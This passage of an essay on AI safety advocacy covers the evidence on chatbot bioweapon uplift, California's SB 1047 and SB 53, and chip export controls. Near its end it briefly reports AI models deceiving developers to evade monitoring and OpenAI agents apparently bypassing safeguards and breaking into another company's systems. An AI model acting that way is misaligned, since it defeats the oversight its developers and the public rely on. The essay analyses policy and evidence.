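Now suppose the researchers also test people who have only the internet, and the chatbot users clearly beat them. He might expect this 60% of the time if chatbots add a lot and 5% of the time if they add nothing:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%

These figures are invented, but they show why a vivid demonstration should hardly have changed his mind.

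1a3orn thought the best evidence in the set came from Anthropic. The company had said that models without safeguards could speed up misuse of biology compared with the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small but growing fast. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that within two or three years AI systems might be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a bioweapon. But Anthropic had not published its data, so outsiders could not check these claims.

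Some of the exaggeration came from how people cited the papers. An overview from CAIS cited the classroom exercise to support the claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens, but Soice and colleagues had written that the students did not have time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a protocol.

1a3orn also examined the funding. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $4 million to CAIS and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Seger worked. 1a3orn suggested that the funder might have been honestly curious and the researchers had unluckily left out the control group. Or the funder might have got what it wanted, "science" just good enough for a footnote in a paper calling for a ban on open models. The truth might also lie between the two.

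### What the researchers and their supporters replied

One of the hackathon paper's authors replied in the comments that the team had discussed including a group limited to Google but decided against it before running the experiment. The author agreed that the paper did not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but maintained that future ones would, because a capable model acts as a cheap expert tutor. The author also asked whether sceptics who thought AI would be useless to bioterrorists would bet that it would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years.

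This dual-use argument is better than the experiment and doesn't depend on it. 1a3orn had asked why, then, the researchers had run an experiment at all. The author replied that policy audiences often don't see how a chatbot could help a non-expert, and that the point would have been less clear if the paper had reported only that experts could get useful answers. So the hackathon served partly as an illustration, but an official who reads "our results suggest" in an abstract will take it for a finding.

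A commenter who disclosed working at SecureBio offered a different defence, arguing that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think would be dangerous to share, such as realistic routes for a non-expert to make a virus, so outsiders see only part of what convinced them. The commenter admitted that this secrecy makes it hard to catch mistakes in how researchers read the evidence. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret information need to be above reproach in everything they do show, and that they should say what would change their minds and pay critics they trust to work with them.

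Other readers thought 1a3orn had been unfair to Seger and colleagues, who had not proposed banning any existing model. They state in a footnote that they do not claim current models are too risky and make no predictions about the next generation. But elsewhere in the paper they call it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. A policymaker who read both passages would not know how worried to be. 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. One of Seger's co-authors agreed that the criticisms of the biological literature and of how strongly the paper had conveyed the case were valid.

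There was less evidence for the suspicion about funding. Someone who had worked for 18 months at a research organisation that received Open Philanthropy money could recall only one project that the funder had suggested. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where one researcher held the view, cited by 1a3orn, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making bioweapons. A funder that paid only for alarming results would have been unlikely to support that institute. Open Philanthropy's grants could still have drawn researchers towards a subject it cared about, a milder and more common kind of bias.

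### Adding a control group

Two studies in early 2024 compared planning a biological attack with and without a language model. In one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of three experts play malicious groups planning an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Judges found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. According to DailyAI, the plans made with AI were marginally worse, and no team produced a workable one. Mouton, a researcher at RAND, said that future models might still supply the knowledge attackers lack.

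In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI described a randomised test of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks, which experts marked without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

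Each half had only about 25 people. By the calculation used above for the climate scientist's Facebook posts, a difference would have to be 0.79 standard deviations, which is large, to have an 80% chance of being detected. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation. Its researchers also noticed that participants found detailed protocols online more easily than expected, which supports 1a3orn's guess about what a search engine could do. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful for designing better ones. But both could have shown that AI made little difference, which 1a3orn had complained the 2023 research could not do.

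### The evidence since 2025

The models then improved quickly. On a 2025 test of practical virology problems, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 notably helped novices plan to acquire bioweapons, which contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). It later placed ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, at that level. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, this means that OpenAI saw a risk of the system meaningfully helping novices.

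Such a classification is a precaution as well as a measurement. In a post about its preparations, OpenAI said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. A company can reasonably apply this principle to its own product. An advocate who quotes the classification to a legislator should explain that it does not mean anyone has shown that novices can make a weapon with the model.

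Two papers from February 2026 show that how much AI helps novices depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had taken four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information. The sample was unevenly divided, with ten people without scientific backgrounds answering all the written and multiple-choice questions and the other 47 doing the coding and longer problems.

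*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment done in a laboratory rather than on a computer. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

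The other results were slightly better for people with AI. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Forecasters had expected 12% of people to finish without AI and 27% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

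The trial weakens 1a3orn's suspicion that funders decide the results in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, paid for it. Each had a representative on its advisory board, though neither controlled the design. The main result was still reassuring.

The 2025 trial also seemed to support the blocker principle, since participants had LLMs as expert tutors and mostly failed anyway. Many people attributed the failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work. But when SecureBio and RAND researchers analysed the models' advice in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), they found that it was often wrong and included recommendations for the wrong materials. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice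 could do now, although correct advice doesn't guarantee a successful experiment.

SecureBio's scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their view deserves weight because they have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but it is expert judgement of the kind that 1a3orn thought insufficient in 2023. The trial is better evidence of what beginners managed to do.

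The most recent warning from a laboratory came in September 2026, when Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and points out that no law required Anthropic to act. Research that could support a weapon does not show that anyone was building one. The cases do strengthen the argument for limits on open weights, because Anthropic could see what these scientists were doing only while they used a model on its own systems.

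Biological design tools, specialised programs that help scientists design molecules or organisms, may make the question of open release more urgent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most are already open-source and lack safeguards. Richard Moulange, one of Seger's co-authors in 2023, expects people will soon ask biological questions of AI agents that run these tools for them. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay had suggested restricting these tools rather than language models, because doing so would be much less intrusive.

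### Early warnings and honest reasons

The 2023 papers predicted the direction of change fairly well. Models became much more useful for planning and troubleshooting, and within two years Anthropic and OpenAI were treating some of their own products as possibly helpful to bioterrorists. Amodei's forecast to Congress was too early if he meant that novices would succeed in a laboratory by mid-2025, but it looks more accurate as a forecast of what models would know.

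The studies offered in 2023 did not support the conclusion that chatbots had already put pandemics within a beginner's reach, and the progress of later models doesn't make that conclusion true of Llama 2. The honest argument at the time was an extrapolation. Models were improving fast, the biology used to develop cures can also be used to kill, and a published model could not be recalled. Gopal and colleagues made that argument too, and they were open about the law they wanted, so they were not stealth advocates in Pielke's sense. But they would have misled fewer readers if they had said in the abstract that they had not tested whether Spicy outperformed a search engine.

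The researchers may have been sincere even though their evidence was weak. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Esvelt published a paper on preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. That is good evidence that he really feared biological threats and wasn't using them as a respectable substitute for a fear of AI takeover. Most of Seger's 21 co-authors have no comparable record. Eli Tyre had the impression that many people in AI policy feared takeover more than bioweapons, but that doesn't establish what any particular co-author thought. If some did fear takeover more, their warning about bioweapons would have been no less accurate, but a legislator who checked it against the trials could still have been wrong about why they had come to see him.

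SecureBio's practice has changed since the dispute. Its researchers worked on the 2026 study that compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet, and they helped explain a laboratory trial whose main result did not support their warnings. These are better reasons to trust them than the accuracy of their early predictions. They still do much of this work with people who share their concerns. Hiring critics as collaborators, as 1a3orn suggested, would test the work more rigorously.

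## What California's SB 1047 said about its purpose

People who draft a safety law have to define the harms it covers, whereas an advocate can leave a danger out of a half-hour briefing. Anyone can compare the definition in California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) with what the bill's supporters told the public. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

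The bill covered only AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing to train, and no such model existed yet. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down and had to adopt a written safety protocol. The developer then had to test the model, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

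Three organisations with different concerns sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of CAIS, which published the extinction statement that Wasil took to Congress. Encode Justice is a youth movement for AI regulation. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published the supporters' account of the fight, someone made a deal to combine that group's requests with the safety provisions.

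### Four kinds of critical harm

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists four kinds of critical harm:

1. Somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, causing mass casualties.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either carried them out or gave precise instructions for them.
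3. A model acting "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" causes mass casualties or $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
4. Some other grave harm to public safety is of comparable severity.

The weapons clause is about misuse. The cyberattack clause is a little broader, because it covers a model that attacks by itself, whether or not anyone told it to. The third clause would cover a misaligned system that killed people on a large scale, but also a fraud program that a criminal started and then ignored. It applies based on how closely people were supervising the model, regardless of whether they could have stopped it. It therefore covers loss of control without distinguishing it from crime or carelessness.

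An earlier version of the bill was slightly more suggestive of machines acting on their own. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing that June, gives the wording as a model "autonomously engaging" in what would be a serious or violent felony. Staff also had such machines in mind when they objected to an exemption for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. They warned that it might excuse a robot's stabbing spree because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The final exemption covers only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which is close to 1a3orn's principle of substitution.

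Other provisions come closer to describing loss of control. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of its weights, if these demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill required developers to be able to halt training as well as the finished model, and to explain in their safety protocols how testing addressed the risk of someone using a model to create another dangerous one.

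The bill's opening findings, where legislators explain why they are acting, are narrower than its rules. In them, legislators warn that AI could "be used to" create new threats, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, if it is not properly subject to human controls. The phrase about human controls is the only hint that the AI itself might be the danger. The bill's definitions cover most of what a person worried about misalignment would want, but someone who read only the findings would think the bill was about terrorists and hackers.

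### What supporters and opponents told people

The staff analysis for the Assembly committee's members mentions extinction directly. It begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, and describes the amended bill as "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of loss of control that could end in human extinction. It also prints the CAIS statement and names its best-known signatories. The sponsors' passages are vaguer. CAIS Action Fund wrote that the nation's security "could be seriously harmed", and Encode Justice mentioned national security and public safety.

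Wiener's public case was also about security. In his July 2024 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he told the two Silicon Valley investment firms that the bill was "focused, narrow, and light touch". Much of the letter corrects claims about cost and liability, such as the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse.

Other opponents criticized the fears that motivated the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that opponents kept dismissing supporters as "doomers" worried about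 science fiction. Whatever one thought of that kind of existential risk, he wrote, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He said the bill addressed "very tangible" dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks.

Wiener had a reason to keep his distance from the doomers. Fortune (2024) reported that he compared the fight between AI safety experts and venture capitalists to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*, and said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

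Taken literally, Wiener's sentence is defensible. He denied that existential risk was the bill's focus, not that the bill covered it, and elsewhere in the letter he called the harms "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". But Lofgren had specifically raised existential risk, and a full answer would have mentioned the clause about models acting with limited oversight. Instead, Wiener referred to loss of control only indirectly, by writing that these were the same types of risk as in President Biden's executive order on AI. Eight days later Nathan Calvin of CAIS Action Fund, who had helped shape the bill, listed those types on the 80,000 Hours podcast as weapons, severe cyberattacks, and AI systems "autonomously causing different types of havoc and evading human control".

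There is no good evidence that Wiener was hiding what he feared most. Astral Codex Ten says that a friend of the blog explained AI risk to him some months before he took up the subject, and that he attended discussion evenings about AI in San Francisco. So he had heard the argument, but he may still have ranked pathogens first. CAIS could not have kept its fear of extinction secret, since it had published the best-known statement on the subject.

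However, the descriptions varied with the audience. After the veto, Astral Codex Ten told its sympathetic readers that the bill was meant to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". Senator Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the bill would have protected the public from cyberattacks, weapons and "automated crime". "Automated crime" is a fair summary of the third clause, but few readers would connect it with an AI system that nobody can stop. The blog's description is also ambiguous, because the blog counts bioterrorism using AI among the "smaller" existential risks.

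### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating AI's "national security implications". He wanted severe consequences for "bad actors". He doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a risky setting.

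This objection is stronger against a law about misuse, since a small program for designing proteins might help a bioterrorist more than a large chatbot does. Someone who mainly fears loss of control has a better reason to start with the largest models, because those are the most likely to outwit their supervisors. Supporters who described the bill as protection against weapons and cyberattacks were therefore leaving out one of the best arguments for its threshold. Calvin instead offered a practical defence. He conceded that the bill would miss some dangerous models, but thought a state law had little chance of stopping the spread of a model that cost $10,000 to train.

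Newsom's published reasons may not have been his real ones. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone opposed the bill for neglecting small models. It suspected that the governor was repaying wealthy allies, among them the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. The account comes from anonymous sources on the losing side and is weak evidence of Newsom's motives. But if donors did decide the matter, supporters would have gained little by describing the bill's purpose differently.

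### Soares and the drafter

Nate Soares thinks advocates should name the danger that actually worries them. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recounts telling friends who were drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit that AI threatens extinction, and to ask for regulation strong enough to prevent it. One of those friends thought the veto proved him badly wrong, arguing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a slightly weaker one might have become law.

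Soares thought politicians saw SB 1047 as an attempt by established companies to capture the regulation of a normal young industry. He based this on remarks such as Senator Ted Cruz's that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance's that it would entrench the big technology companies. The politicians' view made sense to him, because people who really expected everyone to die would not respond by asking for annual reports. He thinks that doing so would "practically be fishy" and that people often notice.

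He understates what the bill did. Besides requiring reports, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general sue for damages. But its penalties do look odd next to the risk of extinction. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the civil penalty for a first violation was capped at $10 million.

There is some evidence that the bill's mild text didn't reassure opponents, who suspected that its backers wanted more. Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the bill's details than about what might follow it, and feared a "first step to shutting down AI development". He also said openly that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures, such as licensing. Soares worried that listeners would doubt the backers' fears were sincere, but the remarks he quotes don't show this. Neither remark mentions SB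 1047, and neither politician he quotes had a vote on it.

Soares concedes that he and his friend each interpreted the evidence to fit what they already believed, so it "didn't actually discriminate between our views". If a veto was about as likely for a bill that was too strong as for one whose message was too timid, the veto couldn't settle the question, just as the 2023 chatbot experiments couldn't without a control group. To learn more, they would need to see what happens to a weaker bill or a blunter one. The friend added that even if plain speaking worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

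In the comments, a reader named Buck replied that people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 were "totally happy to say" it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might reduce extreme risks. If so, they weren't hiding much. Soares answered that "extreme risks" is itself a timid phrase, because it lets the speaker imply a tiny chance one day and a large one the next. He also thought it much easier to say such things in private, or after someone else has raised the subject, than to write them into a draft law.

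Buck thought AI companies and investors had probably persuaded Newsom to veto the bill, and he couldn't see whose opposition a stricter one would have overcome. Soares said he had wanted a differently designed bill, introduced as a response to "a looming danger" that scientists and industry leaders had described. He remembered telling the drafters at the time that this would make the bill *less* likely to pass but better for public debate, though he warned that hindsight might be distorting his memory. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend agreed about the bill's chances but disagreed about how much passing it mattered.

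### The successor

Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026. It names loss of control much more plainly than SB 1047 did. Its findings warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophes through malfunction as well as malicious use, and give hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control" as examples (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). Its definition of catastrophic risk separately lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

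| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Model acting unsupervised | "Limited" oversight, and conduct that would be a crime | "No meaningful" oversight, and a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft |
| Model evading control | No separate entry | Separate entry, with no crime required |
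| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

SB 53 distinguishes between a model operating without human oversight and a model evading the oversight it has, which SB 1047 had combined. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. They must also plan for models that circumvent oversight during internal use. The law still doesn't mention extinction, and developers must report an incident as a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

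SB 53 also prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So a company can't defend a misleading statement just by saying that every sentence was literally true. The rule doesn't apply to advocates.

The new law, SB 53, provides some of the evidence that the argument between Soares and the drafter lacked. It is plainer than SB 1047 about loss of control but requires much less, and Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed it. This supports the friend's view that a milder bill could pass. It also suggests that a bill can mention loss of control and still become law, which should encourage Soares a little. But he had recommended a bill that was both plain and strict, and California hasn't tried one. Circumstances had also changed, since SB 53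 drew on a report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, so he was partly approving his own experts' advice.

Wiener now speaks more bluntly too. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), he and legislators from New York and Illinois asked companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, and warned that researchers might be unable to stop models from "going rogue". They were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had bypassed safeguards and broken into another company's systems. He had no such incident to cite when he answered Lofgren in 2024, so he may be blunter as much because of new evidence as because he is being more candid.

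## Arguing for chip export controls by pointing to China

During the fight over SB 1047, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Many AI safety advocates point to China too, but they do it to win support for U.S. restrictions that would keep Chinese companies from getting the chips used to train the most advanced AI systems.

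Export controls require companies to get their government's permission to sell certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the Biden administration used them to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, which American firms such as Nvidia design, and from the machines used to make them. Nvidia then sold China weaker versions, one of which the government banned a year later.

The Trump administration has changed its chip export policy several times. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the administration scrapped Biden's broadest rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on Nvidia's powerful H200. It blocked sales of a weaker chip, the H20, until Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded the president that America gains if China depends on American chips (Phenomenal World, 2025). The controls cover chip sales but not rentals, so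 Chinese companies can train AI on banned chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

### One policy, two arguments

Suppose the adviser from the half-hour briefing now lobbies for tighter controls. She can give the legislator the power argument, that the country with the best AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, so America should keep the best chips away from China. She may also believe the safety argument, that nobody knows how to keep very capable AI systems under control, and that a country with a long lead could slow down to work on the problem without falling behind.

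Competition with China and the risk of losing control of AI are both reasons to support chip export controls, but they have different implications for how America should use its lead. If the main danger is China, America should lengthen its lead by going as fast as it can, whereas if the danger is losing control of AI, it should be ready to use up some of that lead by slowing down. A legislator who has heard only the argument about China might vote for the controls and then against a pause for American companies.

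The two arguments also suggest different attitudes to Beijing. In a contest for power, one side's gain is the other's loss. But nobody gains if people lose control of AI, so the Chinese government has its own reasons to prevent that, which gives the two governments something to agree on.

Suppose the legislator can either keep the controls or trade them for an agreement under which both countries slow down and admit inspectors. He might put the chances of disaster like this, using invented figures:

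| | China dominates | Loss of control | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the controls | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Agreement that will probably hold | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Agreement that will probably fail | 25% | 12% | 37% |

For simplicity, assume that the two disasters are equally bad and never happen together. If he has heard only about China and thinks an agreement would hold, he sees a 10% risk of disaster with the controls and 15% with the agreement, so he keeps the controls. Once he also hears about loss of control, the totals are 25% and 20%, and he prefers the agreement. But if he expects Beijing to cheat, he prefers the controls either way, and the adviser's omission doesn't change his vote.

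An adviser who thinks an agreement is hopeless may feel entitled to skip the safety argument. But judging whether an agreement could work is the legislator's job, and he won't look into it if he doesn't know there is anything to agree about. She could solve this by adding one sentence saying that she also wants America to have the lead in case it needs to slow down.

### The accusation in Jacobin

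The Biden administration made the power argument when it announced the controls. In one rule, it warned that China was using supercomputers to help design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to analyse battlefield effects. The American socialist magazine Jacobin thought that people with another agenda had helped bring the rule about. Its article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) accused longtermists, who consider improving the far future a moral priority, of "quietly pressing the White House" to be more aggressive because they feared advanced AI in authoritarian hands.

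In February 2024, the same writer's Jacobin article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* said the controls were apparently the work of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. It also said that effective altruist think tanks had used their access to the White House to cast AI as a new arms race.

The claim about influence is well supported. Jason Matheny, who led CSET before going to RAND, worked on technology and national security in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Saif Khan had written repeatedly at CSET in favour of chip controls before joining the National Security Council in 2021. One effective altruist who disagreed with most of the 2023 article accepted that CSET had contributed a great deal to the controls.

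The word "quietly" is harder to defend, because Matheny and Khan had both made their case in testimony to Congress. In March 2021 Khan told senators that the controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. He also urged them to look for ways to work with China to "avoid races to the bottom", in which each side cuts corners to keep up. These two positions are consistent if the purpose of a lead is to reduce the pressure to cut corners, though the writer found the combination paradoxical. The senators therefore heard at least a hint of the safety argument.

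Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had said that "it's hard to think of a topic more important than human survival". That shows he took existential risk seriously, but neither it nor his Senate answer about AGI makes clear how he privately ranked the risks from misaligned AI and a powerful China. A person can worry about both and think chip controls mainly help with one.

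Effective altruists who discussed the 2023 article online disputed several of its facts. One replied that the controls had not wrecked global supply chains and that memory-chip makers were losing money because of an ordinary downturn. The article counted Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, among the longtermists, and several commenters denied that he was one. A critic found this denial too convenient, since a movement can always disown the people it influenced once they do harm. The commenter who disputed the supply-chain claims agreed that the controls had raised tension between China and the West, and found this fairly worrying.

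In a later discussion, after a congressional commission called in late 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, one participant remembered CSET as opposed to escalation. Its early research had shown that China was less advanced in AI than many people in Washington believed, and effective altruists had been involved partly because they thought exaggerated fears were fuelling an arms race. Open Philanthropy had supported CSET's founding, and so had paid for research that debunked hawkish claims. Another participant called the export controls "a pretty central example of hawkishness towards China". The first conceded that they were a more ambiguous case, but said some supporters liked them because they held China back without speeding up American AI.

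CSET's research included evidence that China was behind, which counts against the accusation that these people set out to frighten Washington. The research doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because people can correct exaggerated claims about a rival and still recommend a policy that makes the rivalry worse.

### How Aschenbrenner and Amodei argued for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave both arguments at length in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the 20 to 30 year technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be equally decisive, even against an enemy with nuclear weapons.

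He also says that the United States may have to delay for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make sure that its systems are safe, and that a "healthy lead" would let it "cash in" some of its advantage to do so. After a six-month delay, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop.

Aschenbrenner also tells his readers that he thinks hopes for a safety treaty are "fanciful", because a government worried enough about AI to sign one would also realise that a few months' delay might leave it permanently behind. He contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left both sides with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained little. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. If China accepted safety rules, America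 would promise not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI.

Aschenbrenner ranks his concerns fairly clearly. His first priority is that "the United States must win". Among the dangers to humanity's survival, he puts new weapons of mass destruction ahead of misalignment, though he calls the risk of failing to control superhuman systems extreme. A legislator who preferred a treaty could see where they disagreed with him. They would also see that he doesn't think chip controls are enough, because he believes China could manage with older chips, build power stations faster than America and steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded laboratories.

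Soon after publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy companies and data centres, which stood to gain from the building programme he had called for. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) puts the fund at $45 billion before it collapsed this July. His financial stake gives readers a reason to check his claims about the race, but it is not evidence that he didn't believe them.

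Dario Amodei's case for the controls is narrower. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model called R1, and some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies would put every efficiency gain into building smarter systems. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips to make and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get those chips, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If it couldn't, only America and its allies would have such systems, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI.

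The essay doesn't mention misalignment or say that a lead would allow more time for safety research. In a footnote, Amodei says he doesn't want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and adds, "The goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." A reader would naturally take this to be the only goal. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that America could use some of it for safety research, whereas Amodei wrote only about making it last.

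None of this proves that Amodei was hiding anything. His fears about AI were public, and he may have thought Chinese military power was the best reason for this policy. But he was predicting AI smarter than nearly everyone within two years, and he didn't discuss whether anyone could control it. A legislator deciding how fast America should build such AI needed to know that Amodei considered controlling it an open problem.

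Anthropic's *2028* (2026) fills part of the gap. The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months and again gives authoritarian power as the main reason. But it adds that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts, which it expects to go best when America is well ahead. The paper still doesn't name misalignment or propose using any of the lead to slow down. Amodei separately called this year for a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself, which would use some of the lead, but *2028* doesn't include that proposal.

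### Who else uses the race story

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, traces how companies have used the story of a race with China. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also paid for some of the safety work under discussion. Transformer discloses this, and it doesn't spare the funder's grantees. It found companies citing China in support of very different requests:

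| Who cites China | What they want | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Andreessen Horowitz | Fewer AI laws | Lower costs |
| Scale AI and Palantir | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, looser copyright rules | Cheaper training |
| Nvidia | Fewer chip controls | Sales in China |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |

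Technology executives were already pointing to China in 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition when senators were questioning him about Facebook's misuse of personal data.

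Safety advocates had different reasons for supporting export controls. Transformer describes a group of researchers and officials, several from CSET and RAND, who thought AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first might dominate everyone else. Many of them wanted to slow China down, and few had a commercial stake in chips. Anthropic both worries about catastrophic risk and competes with DeepSeek for customers.

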